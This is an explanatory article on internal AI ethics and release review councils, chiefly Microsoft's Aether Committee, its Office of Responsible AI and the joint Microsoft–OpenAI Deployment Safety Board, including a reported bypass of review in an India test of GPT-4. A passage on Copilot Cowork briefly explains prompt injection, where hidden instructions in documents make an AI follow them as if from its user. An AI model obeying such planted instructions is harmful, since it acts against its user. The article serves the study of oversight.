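# Internal ethics and release review councils at large AI companies

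## What an internal review council is

An internal review council is a standing body of a company's own staff or executives that judges projects, products, sales or model releases against the company's principles. Large AI companies began to set up such councils in the second half of the 2010s. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM, Salesforce and Meta all have or have had one, with members from research, legal, policy and product teams. The councils review anything from a customer's request for face recognition to a chatbot due to launch next month. They may be called committees, boards, offices or advisory groups, but the name is a poor guide to how much power a council has.

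Scholars more often write "ethics board". *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses the term for any collective body meant to promote an organization's ethical behavior, whether its members are employees or outsiders. Employees can get information more easily because they know the company and its people. But senior managers can disband an internal board at any time, and members who argue for an unpopular measure have little protection from reprisals. Much therefore depends on the reporting line, the chain of managers who oversee a body or its staff and set their pay and budget. Companies do change reporting lines; according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), the company had recently moved its central review team into its compliance office.

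### Neighboring bodies

A company's board of directors sits above management. It sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace the chief executive. A review council works under management and can do none of these things. Many directors work part-time and depend on managers for information, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could also serve as the directors' ally inside the company.

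Members of external panels, unlike employees, can resign in public and keep their day jobs. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven members of an outside ethics board resigned in 2022 when the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, amid protests over who was on it. Meta's Oversight Board, also external, makes binding decisions, but about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Some arrangements are partly internal and partly external. BSR's *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards* describes hybrid boards that seat employees beside outside experts. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that evaluators from four outside organizations had begun working on its premises.

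Finally, safety teams run the tests whose results a council reads. Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose staff attack the company's own systems to find flaws, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This was news about testers, which is easy to mistake for news about a council. OpenAI's council, the Safety Advisory Group, is a separate body, though it would have less evidence to review without the team.

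### What they review and how much they can decide

In an ethics review, a company considers whether it should take on a particular use, customer or project at all. In a release review, it considers whether a finished model or product is safe enough to launch, and on what conditions. Microsoft does both. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), its staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 cases of "sensitive use" from July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft defines a sensitive use as a use of AI whose possible harm is high enough to require extra review because it could injure someone, affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. The two kinds of review overlap in practice, and Microsoft classes both as pre-release oversight.

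Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, have their own release review rules. A company publishes these rules in a frontier safety framework, which states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" level of hacking ability, for example, may not launch until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI first assigned that level in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, to Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Companies write these rules themselves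 and can revise them. Two weeks before OpenAI assigned the "Critical" level, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework as Astra neared the threshold.

Some review councils only advise, while others must approve work before it can proceed. OpenAI's group is advisory under the 2025 framework, because the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can make it without the group. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners, eight of whom had a review board where they worked. Five of the eight boards could decide whether a system went ahead, and all five were in health care or finance. The only board at a technology company did not have that power. A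 single board is weak evidence, but health care and finance did have strong habits of regulation and risk management before AI arrived.

Merck takes a middle position, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. Its leaders make the final decision, but they must explain it in writing if they reject the ethics board's advice.

Even a council with decision-making power gets that power from company rules, not from law. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Executives who grant a council a veto can take it back, so a case where the council refused something they wanted is stronger evidence of its power than its charter.

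### One request, step by step

In an invented case, a city's transit authority asks a cloud company for a system that compares faces on station cameras with a list of banned passengers. The account manager hopes to sign the contract before the quarter ends. The steps below follow Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, with details from other companies.

The review starts when the account manager describes the deal on an intake form. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions and software routes them to the requirements that apply. For this deal, the answers should lead to ethics reviewers because it involves cameras in public places. But the manager may never file the form, or may describe the deal as an upgrade to an existing camera contract. A bypass is a launch or deal that goes ahead without a review the company's own rules required. Some rules make bypasses easier than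 others. In the study by Hadley and colleagues, four of the eight boards covered every model, while one reviewed work only on request.

The reviewers then gather facts. They ask who goes on the list and for how long, how often the system mistakes one face for another, and what a guard does when it reports a match. Most of the answers come from the people who want the deal. If those people supply accuracy figures for well-lit portraits, but the cameras look down on dim platforms, the reviewers will approve the system based on accuracy the customer won't get. Wrong facts do the most damage at this step because everyone later in the process relies on them.

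The reviewers then search for precedent. Google compares its process to case law, in which one decision can guide the next. Suppose the company has already declined to sell face recognition on the open market. The sales team will argue that face recognition limited to a closed list and a single customer is narrower. If the reviewers accept that argument, the next transit authority will cite this deal as precedent.

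They also consult specialists in privacy, security and machine learning fairness, and sometimes outsiders such as human rights experts. A fairness specialist might find that the error rate is far higher for some groups of passengers than for others, but this only helps if somebody asks for that finding before the contract is due.

Staff reviewers can settle routine cases and escalate hard ones to senior executives. Google escalates decisions that might affect several products. Microsoft's Aether Committee often gave senior leaders several options with the tradeoffs of each, instead of a single recommendation, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on the website of Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who co-founded the committee. Executives override reviewers when they go ahead with something the reviewers advised against. Overriding an advisory body is allowed under the company's rules,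 while bypassing it breaks them, though people often lump the two together.

In many cases, the council approves a project with conditions instead of refusing it. It might approve the transit deal if a court order supports every name on the list, a guard checks each match by eye, and the system deletes other passengers' images within a day. Similarly, Google reported after its first 100 or so reviews that most cases had been consistent with its principles, that it had modified some, and that it had held back a small number, including a general-purpose face recognition service.

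The last step is follow-up after launch. A year later, somebody should check that the guard still looks at the matches and that the list hasn't tripled. Seven of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said continued monitoring was difficult. If nobody checks a condition, it can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, so there is no override to report.

Speed matters throughout a review, but approval times vary widely. One interviewee in finance described near-instant approval for low-risk models and two weeks to a month for complex ones, while another in health care described a process of more than a year. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible practice and profit. A release review follows much the same steps, except that it uses test reports instead of a sales form, and the deadline is a launch date instead of the end of the quarter.

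### Timeline

The earliest of these bodies did ethics review. Dedicated bodies for the release of frontier models came later.

- 2016: Horvitz and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, found the Aether Committee. A working group proposes the criteria for sensitive uses the next year.
- 2018: Google publishes its AI Principles in June. In December Walker (2018), a Google vice president, describes the company's review process. Salesforce opens its Office of Ethical and Humane Use the same year, and IBM's AI Ethics Board dates from the same period.
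- 2019: Microsoft creates an Office of Responsible AI, which takes over the review of sensitive uses from Aether.
- 2021: Microsoft and OpenAI form a joint Deployment Safety Board.
- 2023: OpenAI creates its Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Other developers publish frameworks over the following years, Microsoft in February 2025.
- 2026: OpenAI calls, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put a review well ahead of launch.

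### Where the evidence comes from

Councils meet in private, and what outsiders know about them comes from four kinds of source.

Company reports give the most detail on procedure and are the only source for caseloads, but the company chooses what to count. Microsoft's headline figures are totals of cases reviewed, which measure the reviewers' workload but not how often they stopped anything. Companies also have little reason to publish cases in which a product team avoided review. A report that names a product the company held back, as Google's did in 2018, is more useful than any total.

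Press investigations cover what those reports omit, especially cases where a company bypassed or overrode its reviewers. Reporters depend on people willing to talk, who often have a grievance, and they rarely cover reviews that went smoothly. Companies often dispute the reporting. In the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team, a newspaper and the company gave conflicting accounts, and outsiders could not check either one.

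Sworn testimony is rarer and carries a penalty for lying, but it is given in a dispute between opposing sides. In the spring of 2026, a federal court in Oakland tried Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. The source of each claim also matters. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported a contention by Musk's lawyer that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was necessary. The lawyer presented this as an assumption to an expert on nonprofit governance, paid $1,500 an hour by Musk's side, who gave an opinion on what it would mean if true.

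At the start of the trial, the judge warned the lawyers that it was not about the safety risks of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She later accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims concerned a charitable mission, so their dismissal did not settle whether any particular model skipped its review.

Interview studies come closest to describing daily practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 relied on interviews. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. So this literature mostly reports what people remember and choose to tell researchers, and most of those people work in the West. Five of the review's nine authors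 work at Microsoft Research, which doesn't invalidate the review but is relevant when the subject is Microsoft.

The choice of interviewee matters as well. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who were mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers told participants they were interested in organizational barriers and challenges, which will attract more complaints than success stories. The product managers with whom ethics staff disagreed hardly appear. Hadley and colleagues also favored technical staff over executives, and they withheld the names of their boards to protect the interviewees, so nobody can compare their findings with a particular company's own account.

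Almost none of their interviewees could define success for a review board, because a harm that the board prevents leaves nothing to count, whatever source a researcher uses. Some boards counted reviews and approvals. One in finance measured success by the absence of public failures, which gives a board that averted a disaster the same score as one that never faced any. One interviewee said that staff in these roles were often among the first to lose their jobs, since the usual performance metrics gave them no credit for preventing harm.

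## Microsoft's Aether Committee and its review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's Aether Committee is the oldest council among the ten cases. Eric Horvitz and Brad Smith founded it in 2016, the year Microsoft drafted its first AI principles, and Horvitz has chaired it. According to Horvitz's website, the name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short Microsoft overview from 2020, expands it as "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research", and later company documents keep that version.

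The committee's members came from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy teams across Microsoft. Natasha Crampton was its lead counsel. She later set up the office that took over much of Aether's work, according to her UN Global Compact speaker biography, *Natasha Crampton*.

Aether set up working groups, each co-chaired by experts in its subject. By 2020 their topics included sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explaining a model's reasoning, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. Most of the groups worked much like research teams, writing guidelines and building software such as Fairlearn, which checks whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. A 2019 Aether project on certifying where photos and videos come from led to a technical standard, and the coalition behind it now has more than 100 member companies.

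Unlike the other groups, the sensitive uses group reviewed individual cases. It proposed criteria for a sensitive use and a special review that could hold a project back before launch. The group discussed each case, compared it with earlier ones and wrote guidance for the product team. It passed new or difficult cases to the full committee, which took unresolved questions to the company's most senior executives.

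In training material for other organizations, Microsoft says its Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters, while Aether advises. But Aether had an unusual advantage for an advisory body, because one of its founders was the company's president.

### The Office of Responsible AI

In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, and Crampton left the committee's legal work to lead it. Besides the reviews it took over from Aether, the Office writes the company-wide rules for AI, prepares employees and customers to follow them, and works on public policy, so the people who apply Microsoft's rules also help shape new laws.

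Horvitz describes the change as a way to formalize several of Aether's functions. The volume of work alone would justify it. Based on totals Microsoft published later, employees submitted roughly 600 possible sensitive uses in the first four years. A committee of experts can debate a few hard cases, but someone has to register the rest, find precedents and check that each product team gets an answer.

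The Office's main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard. A team building a generative AI application under the Standard starts with an impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and how the team plans to prevent that harm. Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest rewrite, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

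An ordinary product only has to meet the Standard, but for a sensitive use, the Office's reviewers add requirements for that one project, which often go further than the Standard. The Office has more power than Aether because it can set launch conditions that product teams are supposed to meet. In Microsoft's account, though, the most serious cases still end up with the executives, who could presumably overrule the Office as well as Aether.

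### When a use counts as sensitive

Microsoft considers a use of AI sensitive if it could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or limit human rights. Its examples are a system that sets priorities for access to health care, a factory safety alert system, and cameras in public spaces that might discourage people from gathering.

The fullest version of the tests is on Horvitz's website. Legal status includes immigration and marital status, and whether the authorities recognize someone as a minor, a guardian or a person with a disability. Life opportunities include credit, housing, insurance, education and work, and the terms on which people get them. A model that sets the interest rate on a loan would therefore count, even if it never turned anyone down. The rights listed include privacy, freedom of movement and peaceful assembly.

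Horvitz calls the definition remarkably stable, which is true of its three headings but less true of the threshold for calling a use sensitive. On Horvitz's website, a use is sensitive if it has a "significant probability" of causing one of these harms. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), it is enough that a reasonably foreseeable use or misuse could cause one. A tool that is safe for nearly everybody but could help a stalker follow a victim might count as sensitive only under the second version. Microsoft's training material is narrower in one place, where it covers AI that might directly lead to the denial of a service, and broader in another, where it includes almost any scenario involving children.

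Some uses never reach this stage because the Office has already imposed specific limits on them. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, distinguishes these restricted uses from sensitive ones. Microsoft may not deploy another company's AI application for a use that falls into a restricted category. The company added restrictions to match the European Union's AI Act, which bans social scoring, for example. A standing ban has an advantage over a review because a salesperson with a large contract can't argue for an exception. It also removes some of the clearest refusals from the casework.

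### A request for police face recognition

Microsoft has published one case in enough detail to follow it through most of the review process. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training unit for other companies, describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Microsoft names neither the agency nor the year.

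An employee began the process by submitting all three uses through a central intake tool. Microsoft requires employees to report sensitive uses and trains both sellers and engineers to recognize them. Training sellers makes sense for a case like this one, where a customer made the request before any product team had built anything.

The tool sends each report to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on the rules in addition to a full-time job. Leaders of the engineering and sales teams nominate champs from their own teams. Microsoft wants champs to focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". This puts someone who knows the rules close to the work, early enough to change it. But a champ may report to the same managers as the people whose deal is under review, which makes it awkward to object.

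The champ then worked with the Office, the customer, and the Microsoft staff responsible for the account to gather the facts. If an earlier decision covers a case, the reviewers can apply it and end the review. Here they judged that each of the three uses touched on at least one of the tests, so they escalated all three to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group.

The working group decided that Microsoft would not support the use at traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the institutions around it were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. According to Microsoft's training material, such systems are also more likely to misidentify women and minorities, who could then face wrongful arrest more often. The group allowed a trial version for the two uses inside prisons, provided that staff kept control over the system and received training, the customer and Microsoft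 exchanged feedback, and the customer came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

A case can go on to the full Aether Committee and then to the Senior Leadership Team. Microsoft does not mention either of them taking up this case. If neither did, a working group inside an advisory body made the decision in practice. Staff then explained the problems to the customer, who decided not to pursue the use in traffic stops.

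The reviewers split one request into parts, turned down the part with the most exposure to the public and put conditions on the rest, which is good evidence that the process can change a deal. There is less evidence that it can withstand pressure. The agency dropped the traffic stops from its request after an explanation, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would still have refused if the agency had threatened to take the whole contract elsewhere. Microsoft does not say whether the prison trial went ahead or whether anyone checked the conditions.

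The reasoning is also open to question. The agency asked to check drivers' identities, but Microsoft describes the use it refused as a search for "persons of interest", which is a different task. To check an identity, software compares a driver's face with a single photograph, such as the one on a license. To search for persons of interest, it compares the face with a list, and each added name increases the chance of a false match. Microsoft does not explain the difference, and refusing the search would not necessarily rule out the identity check.

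The objection to traffic stops was mainly about accuracy in uncontrolled surroundings. A prison is more controlled, with a known population, and a mistake there is easier to notice and correct. But prisoners can't refuse to take part, so on the human rights test their case is arguably at least as hard as the drivers'. The working group also called the traffic stops premature, so its answer could change once the software improves. Better software would not address the objection that police face recognition makes surveillance cheap.

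The final reviewers have changed since the 2019 handover. The Office now has a Sensitive Uses team that handles most of the reviews and refers cases with an especially high impact to the Sensitive Uses Panel. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the panel as professionals from research, policy and engineering with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security. The training unit includes both the Office and Aether's working group, so either Aether kept reviewing individual cases for a while after the handover, or Microsoft described an older case in newer terms.

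### Limits on Microsoft's own products

The cases Microsoft has described since 2024 are mostly about its own products, so the reviewers' questions are different. People would ask what a tool for radiologists does when it is wrong, but few would ask whether Microsoft should make it at all. These cases are closer to release review than to the ethics review of the police request.

Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot, went through a sensitive use review before its launch in October 2024. One danger was that the system might imitate a real person's voice. The reviewers arranged for internal and outside teams to attack the system, and worked with the product team on tests for voice risks. The team then built a mechanism that blocks any speech that differs too much from the voices a user can choose.

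In the same report, Microsoft describes Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report. A draft might mention something that the radiologist never found, or leave out where in the body a finding was. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft without a radiologist's approval. By the end of the public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits at most. Microsoft presents this as a success. The high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good, or that tired radiologists had stopped reading them closely. Microsoft lists excessive reliance on AI output among the main concerns in its health care reviews. Comparing the drafts with summaries that other radiologists wrote independently would be a more useful test than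 measuring acceptance rates.

A review can permit content that an ordinary filter would block. Copilot for Security helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, and the evidence they need to read may include malicious code or offensive material. The product team submitted the product for review early in development, with help from its champ. The team settled on a design that shows such material when the analyst asks for it.

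Two products from 2026 raised the question of what AI may do without asking. One, Copilot Cowork, can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. Its main risk is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions, which people who want to save time will tend to do. Cowork also refuses to judge an individual employee's performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

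The reviewers and the product team for Copilot Health worried that its answers might rely on poor sources and that users might leave out vital details. For example, a user with a sore calf may not think to mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The product now asks follow-up questions, if the user agrees, and shows material from Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. More than 250 clinicians helped test it. Microsoft opened it to some adults in the United States in May 2026.

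All five products reached users. In describing them, Microsoft rarely distinguishes what the reviewers demanded from what the product team had already planned. A team that builds health software would probably consult doctors even without an Office of Responsible AI. The evidence for the reviewers' influence is stronger where Microsoft ties a safeguard to their requirements, as it does with Smart Impression.

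Microsoft's training material mentions teams that received advice not to proceed with a project because the company could not deliver it in line with its principles. Horvitz writes that sensitive use reviews have led the company to decline some customers' projects and limit others. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. None of these statements includes a number, so the rate of refusal is unknown.

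### The yearly case counts

Microsoft publishes how many cases it receives, but not in the same way each year. In its 2024 report, Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. The 2025 report's section on sensitive uses gives percentages but no yearly total. In the 2026 report, Microsoft counted more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Subtracting these totals gives only a rough estimate for the missing years, since most of the figures are minimums.

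| Period | Submissions | What they involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | About 600, by subtraction | No breakdown |
| 2023 | 300 | Nearly 70% generative AI |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550, by subtraction | 77% generative AI in 2024 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | More than 30% AI agents or other autonomous tools |

The Office now receives nearly two cases every working day. The Senior Leadership Team can't be examining more than a small fraction of them, so the Office and the panel must hold most of the practical power to approve, limit or discourage a project. Formal descriptions of who decides are misleading on this point because they focus on the rare cases that reach the leadership team.

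Custom systems for particular customers have become the smaller part of the caseload, at nearly 30% of the latest year's cases, or about 135. Of those, almost 21% (fewer than 30) were in health care and life sciences, and 10% (about 13) were in financial services. Microsoft does not give a figure for police or military customers, though refusals there would interest outsiders most.

Submissions rose by about half between 2023 and the latest year, a modest increase for a period in which Microsoft added generative AI to much of what it sells. This may be partly because a separate release review handles most generative products. If an employee answers the intake questions wrongly, a sensitive use could go to that review and never reach the specialists. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to the intake step but has not published how many errors they find.

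### Uses that reviewers may not see

Microsoft can review a sensitive use only if someone at the company knows what the AI is for. According to the 2025 report, employees must submit AI systems that Microsoft develops or deploys. But customers can also rent computing power or a general-purpose model from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and build their own systems. Microsoft employees may never learn enough about these systems to file a case.

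Microsoft has other controls for such customers. In 2024 they had to register for access to OpenAI's models on Azure, attest that their use was approved, and accept a code of conduct. Only approved customers could change the settings for content filters and abuse monitoring. Registration lets Microsoft turn a customer away, and monitoring can catch some misuse later. But attestation relies on the customer's honesty, and a customer may find a new purpose for a system long after signing up. The prison case had a condition meant to address this problem, which required the agency to return to Microsoft before it extended the system. Such a condition is easier to enforce when Microsoft's own staff are building the system.

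Employees who notice a problem can report it outside the review chain. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. The policy could help when a manager discourages a submission, or when an engineer finds that a customer's stated purpose was false. Microsoft has not said how many of these reports it has received or how it handled them, so there is little basis for judging how often a sensitive use bypasses the review.

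### Aether and the Office in late 2026

Crampton still leads the Office of Responsible AI as the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer. She signed the foreword to the 2026 report, and Microsoft listed her under that title on its policy blog on September 1, 2026. The Office writes the rules, runs the sensitive use reviews and oversees the champs.

Above it is the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2023) reported that the council was already in place when Crampton announced plans in May 2023 to hire more responsible AI staff. The council meets quarterly, and its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, each responsible for their own division's compliance. They can order a product team to comply, which an outside expert could not,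 but they also run the divisions that want to launch the products. Microsoft describes the council's job as oversight of the whole program and does not say that it rules on individual cases. The Office's leaders also report to a committee of the board of directors.

Aether's place is less clear. After 2019 it concentrated on advising executives, the Office and engineers about new technology. One of its methods is what Horvitz calls a Laser study, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on a single technology and report to senior leaders. Such studies covered early versions of GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The product teams received the experts' guidance months before general release, but Horvitz does not say which recommendations they followed.

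In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies program. Its staff examine new abilities, such as AI that remembers its users or operates a computer for them, and guide product teams before the company has a formal policy. This work resembles what Aether kept when it gave up casework. The 2025 report still named Aether among the teams that help identify and manage risks. The 2026 report's description of the people and processes behind Microsoft's AI governance covers the board, the council, the division leaders and the champs, but not Aether. The omission does not prove that the committee has closed or stopped giving advice, but the Office now clearly holds the power to review individual cases.

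## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews what Microsoft builds and sells, but the frontier models in many of its products came from OpenAI. In 2021 the two companies set up the Deployment Safety Board to jointly review releases of such models. It is the only one of the ten councils that two companies have shared. Former employees and directors of OpenAI have described its lapses under oath, so outsiders know more about those lapses than about the board's rules.

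The safety board is separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In late 2022 and 2023, some directors came to doubt what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them about safety reviews.

### The published procedure

Microsoft (2023) described the joint review in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or before either company puts it into a product. The review includes "capability discovery", Microsoft's term for finding out what the model can do.

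Teams from the companies document for the safety board how they looked for possible harms, measured them and tried to reduce them. The teams draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and on OpenAI's experience of building and launching models. They include results from outside evaluators and from people who attacked the model to test it, where appropriate.

Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of each product that uses the model. Some problems, such as writing convincing scam emails when asked, can occur in any product that uses the model. Others depend on the product. A search engine that gives a wrong answer about a medicine does less harm if it also links to a reliable page, and only a review of the finished search engine would check for the link.

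Microsoft says the companies created the process well before any regulation or outside commitment called for one, which is a point in its favor. The voluntary commitments that Microsoft and other developers made at the White House came two years later, in July 2023.

Microsoft left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the safety board's power. It named no members and did not say how many came from each company. It did not give the thresholds, or explain how members reached decisions or what happened if the two companies disagreed. It said "several" frontier models had gone through the process but named only GPT-4.

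These gaps matter more for a joint body than for an ordinary council. If each company had a veto, either could have stopped the other's launches. If one company had the final word, the other could only advise. People who worked at OpenAI describe the safety board's approval as a requirement, which would give the board the power to decide, but they do not explain who could enforce that requirement.

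Microsoft calls the Deployment Safety Board a joint body, while reports of the 2026 trial usually call it OpenAI's own. Both descriptions probably refer to the same board. Without a list of members, it is hard to know whether Microsoft took part in every review, including reviews of models that OpenAI planned to release itself.

### The review of GPT-4

OpenAI began preparing GPT-4 for launch in early August 2022. The GPT-4 System Card, a safety report on the model, describes this work as testing the model, changing its behavior through training, and adding safeguards around it, such as monitoring for misuse. OpenAI believed the work had reduced the risks but not eliminated them.

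Microsoft started its own analysis in late summer. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its testers worked with OpenAI's to try to make the model produce harmful responses before it had safeguards. The results helped OpenAI improve the model and gave Microsoft a first idea of the protections a search chatbot would need.

By the end of 2022 the companies had months of test results to put before the safety board. Microsoft has confirmed that GPT-4 went through the joint review, but has not said when, what the board concluded or whether it set conditions. The date matters because GPT-4 reached the public in stages. Microsoft tested a version in India in late 2022 and launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, while OpenAI released the model in March. The review could have been done in time for OpenAI's release but too late for the India test and the Bing launch.

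### The India test

In late 2022, Microsoft let people in India use a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the safety board had evaluated the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on preparing for highly capable AI, testified about this in May 2026. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation describes the same incident but calls the model an early version of ChatGPT. Campbell's description fits better with Microsoft's statement that it worked with GPT-4 for months before the public release.

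Users complained about the chatbot at the time, but OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. The New Yorker reports that Altman had briefed them for many hours without mentioning it. As Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur and one of the directors, left a meeting in December 2022, an employee pulled her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

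If the rule Microsoft described in 2023 already applied in 2022, the test bypassed it. Members of the public were using the system, and the thresholds concern what a model can do, however few people use it. Both facts weaken the argument Microsoft could perhaps have made, that a small test is not a release. Microsoft's public statements about the test have changed over time, so Campbell's sworn account is more reliable.

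Both companies bear some responsibility. Microsoft ran the test and skipped a review it had helped design. In a company of that size, the Bing team may not have known about the rule, but in that case Microsoft had failed to tell the people who most needed to know. OpenAI supplied the model, and its directors should not have had to learn from a conversation after a meeting how a partner was using it.

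Campbell objected because she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful, though she did not think this version of GPT-4 posed a huge risk. It is also reasonable to oppose a review before every small test, since these tests help developers find problems and reviews would slow that down. That argument is less persuasive here because the companies had been collecting evidence since the summer of the kind the safety board needed, so a review in the autumn need not have taken long.

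### The launch of the Bing chatbot

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023, reportedly despite warnings from OpenAI. Either OpenAI could veto a launch through the safety board and did not use that power, or the joint review gave it little more than a chance to object.

Microsoft had taken its own precautions. A team from several disciplines attacked the chatbot in many rounds of testing, and other testers used it normally and looked for faults. Users had to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account. Bing based its answers on search results and linked to them, and separate software checked both questions and answers for harmful content.

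Microsoft automated part of the testing to cover more conversations than people could read. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harm, and a program simulated the user. GPT-4 then labeled the results, using guidelines that Microsoft refined until the model's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. Testers can use this method to repeat thousands of conversations after each change to the product. Its weakness is that the chatbot also ran on GPT-4, so the model checking it could have the same blind spots.

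The preview still revealed that Bing could become repetitive or unhelpful in very long chats, or drift from the tone Microsoft intended. Microsoft had to fix this in public by limiting the number of exchanges in each chat. Testers who judge one answer at a time can easily miss a fault that appears only after many exchanges. Real users are more likely to run into it, so complaints from the India test would have been useful evidence for the safety board before the February launch.

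It is unclear whether the safety board considered that launch. Microsoft credits its engineers, researchers, Office of Responsible AI and Aether Committee with helping to develop the new Bing responsibly, but the joint board is not on that list. The omission proves little, since the joint board reviewed models and Microsoft's own staff reviewed products.

Accounts also conflict over whether the version of the model Bing used had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to respond. The companies could have reviewed the finished GPT-4 properly while Bing ran on an earlier version that behaved differently. To rule this out, Microsoft would have to publish the date of the approval and the exact version it covered.

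### Features that lacked approval

At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved various features in the forthcoming GPT-4, according to The New Yorker. Helen Toner, a director and an expert on AI policy, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for a specific task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

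These two were understandably controversial. A customer who fine-tunes a model can weaken its habit of refusing harmful requests, on purpose or by accident, so tests of the original model are no longer a good guide to the customer's version. An assistant that acts for its user can do damage that a chatbot can't, because it acts on a bad answer before anyone has read it.

Altman's assurance may have been partly true, since Toner's discovery concerned two of several features. He may have confused approved features with ones still under review. But if he made a mistake, it was about the features for which a director would most want an honest answer.

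The directors had received a false report of what the reviewers had decided, but this was not a bypass of the review, because GPT-4 was still months from release. The safety panel deserves credit for having records that allowed Toner to check the chief executive's claim and find that it was wrong. However, she had to ask for them, and a director who accepted the summary would have left the meeting believing that everything had been approved.

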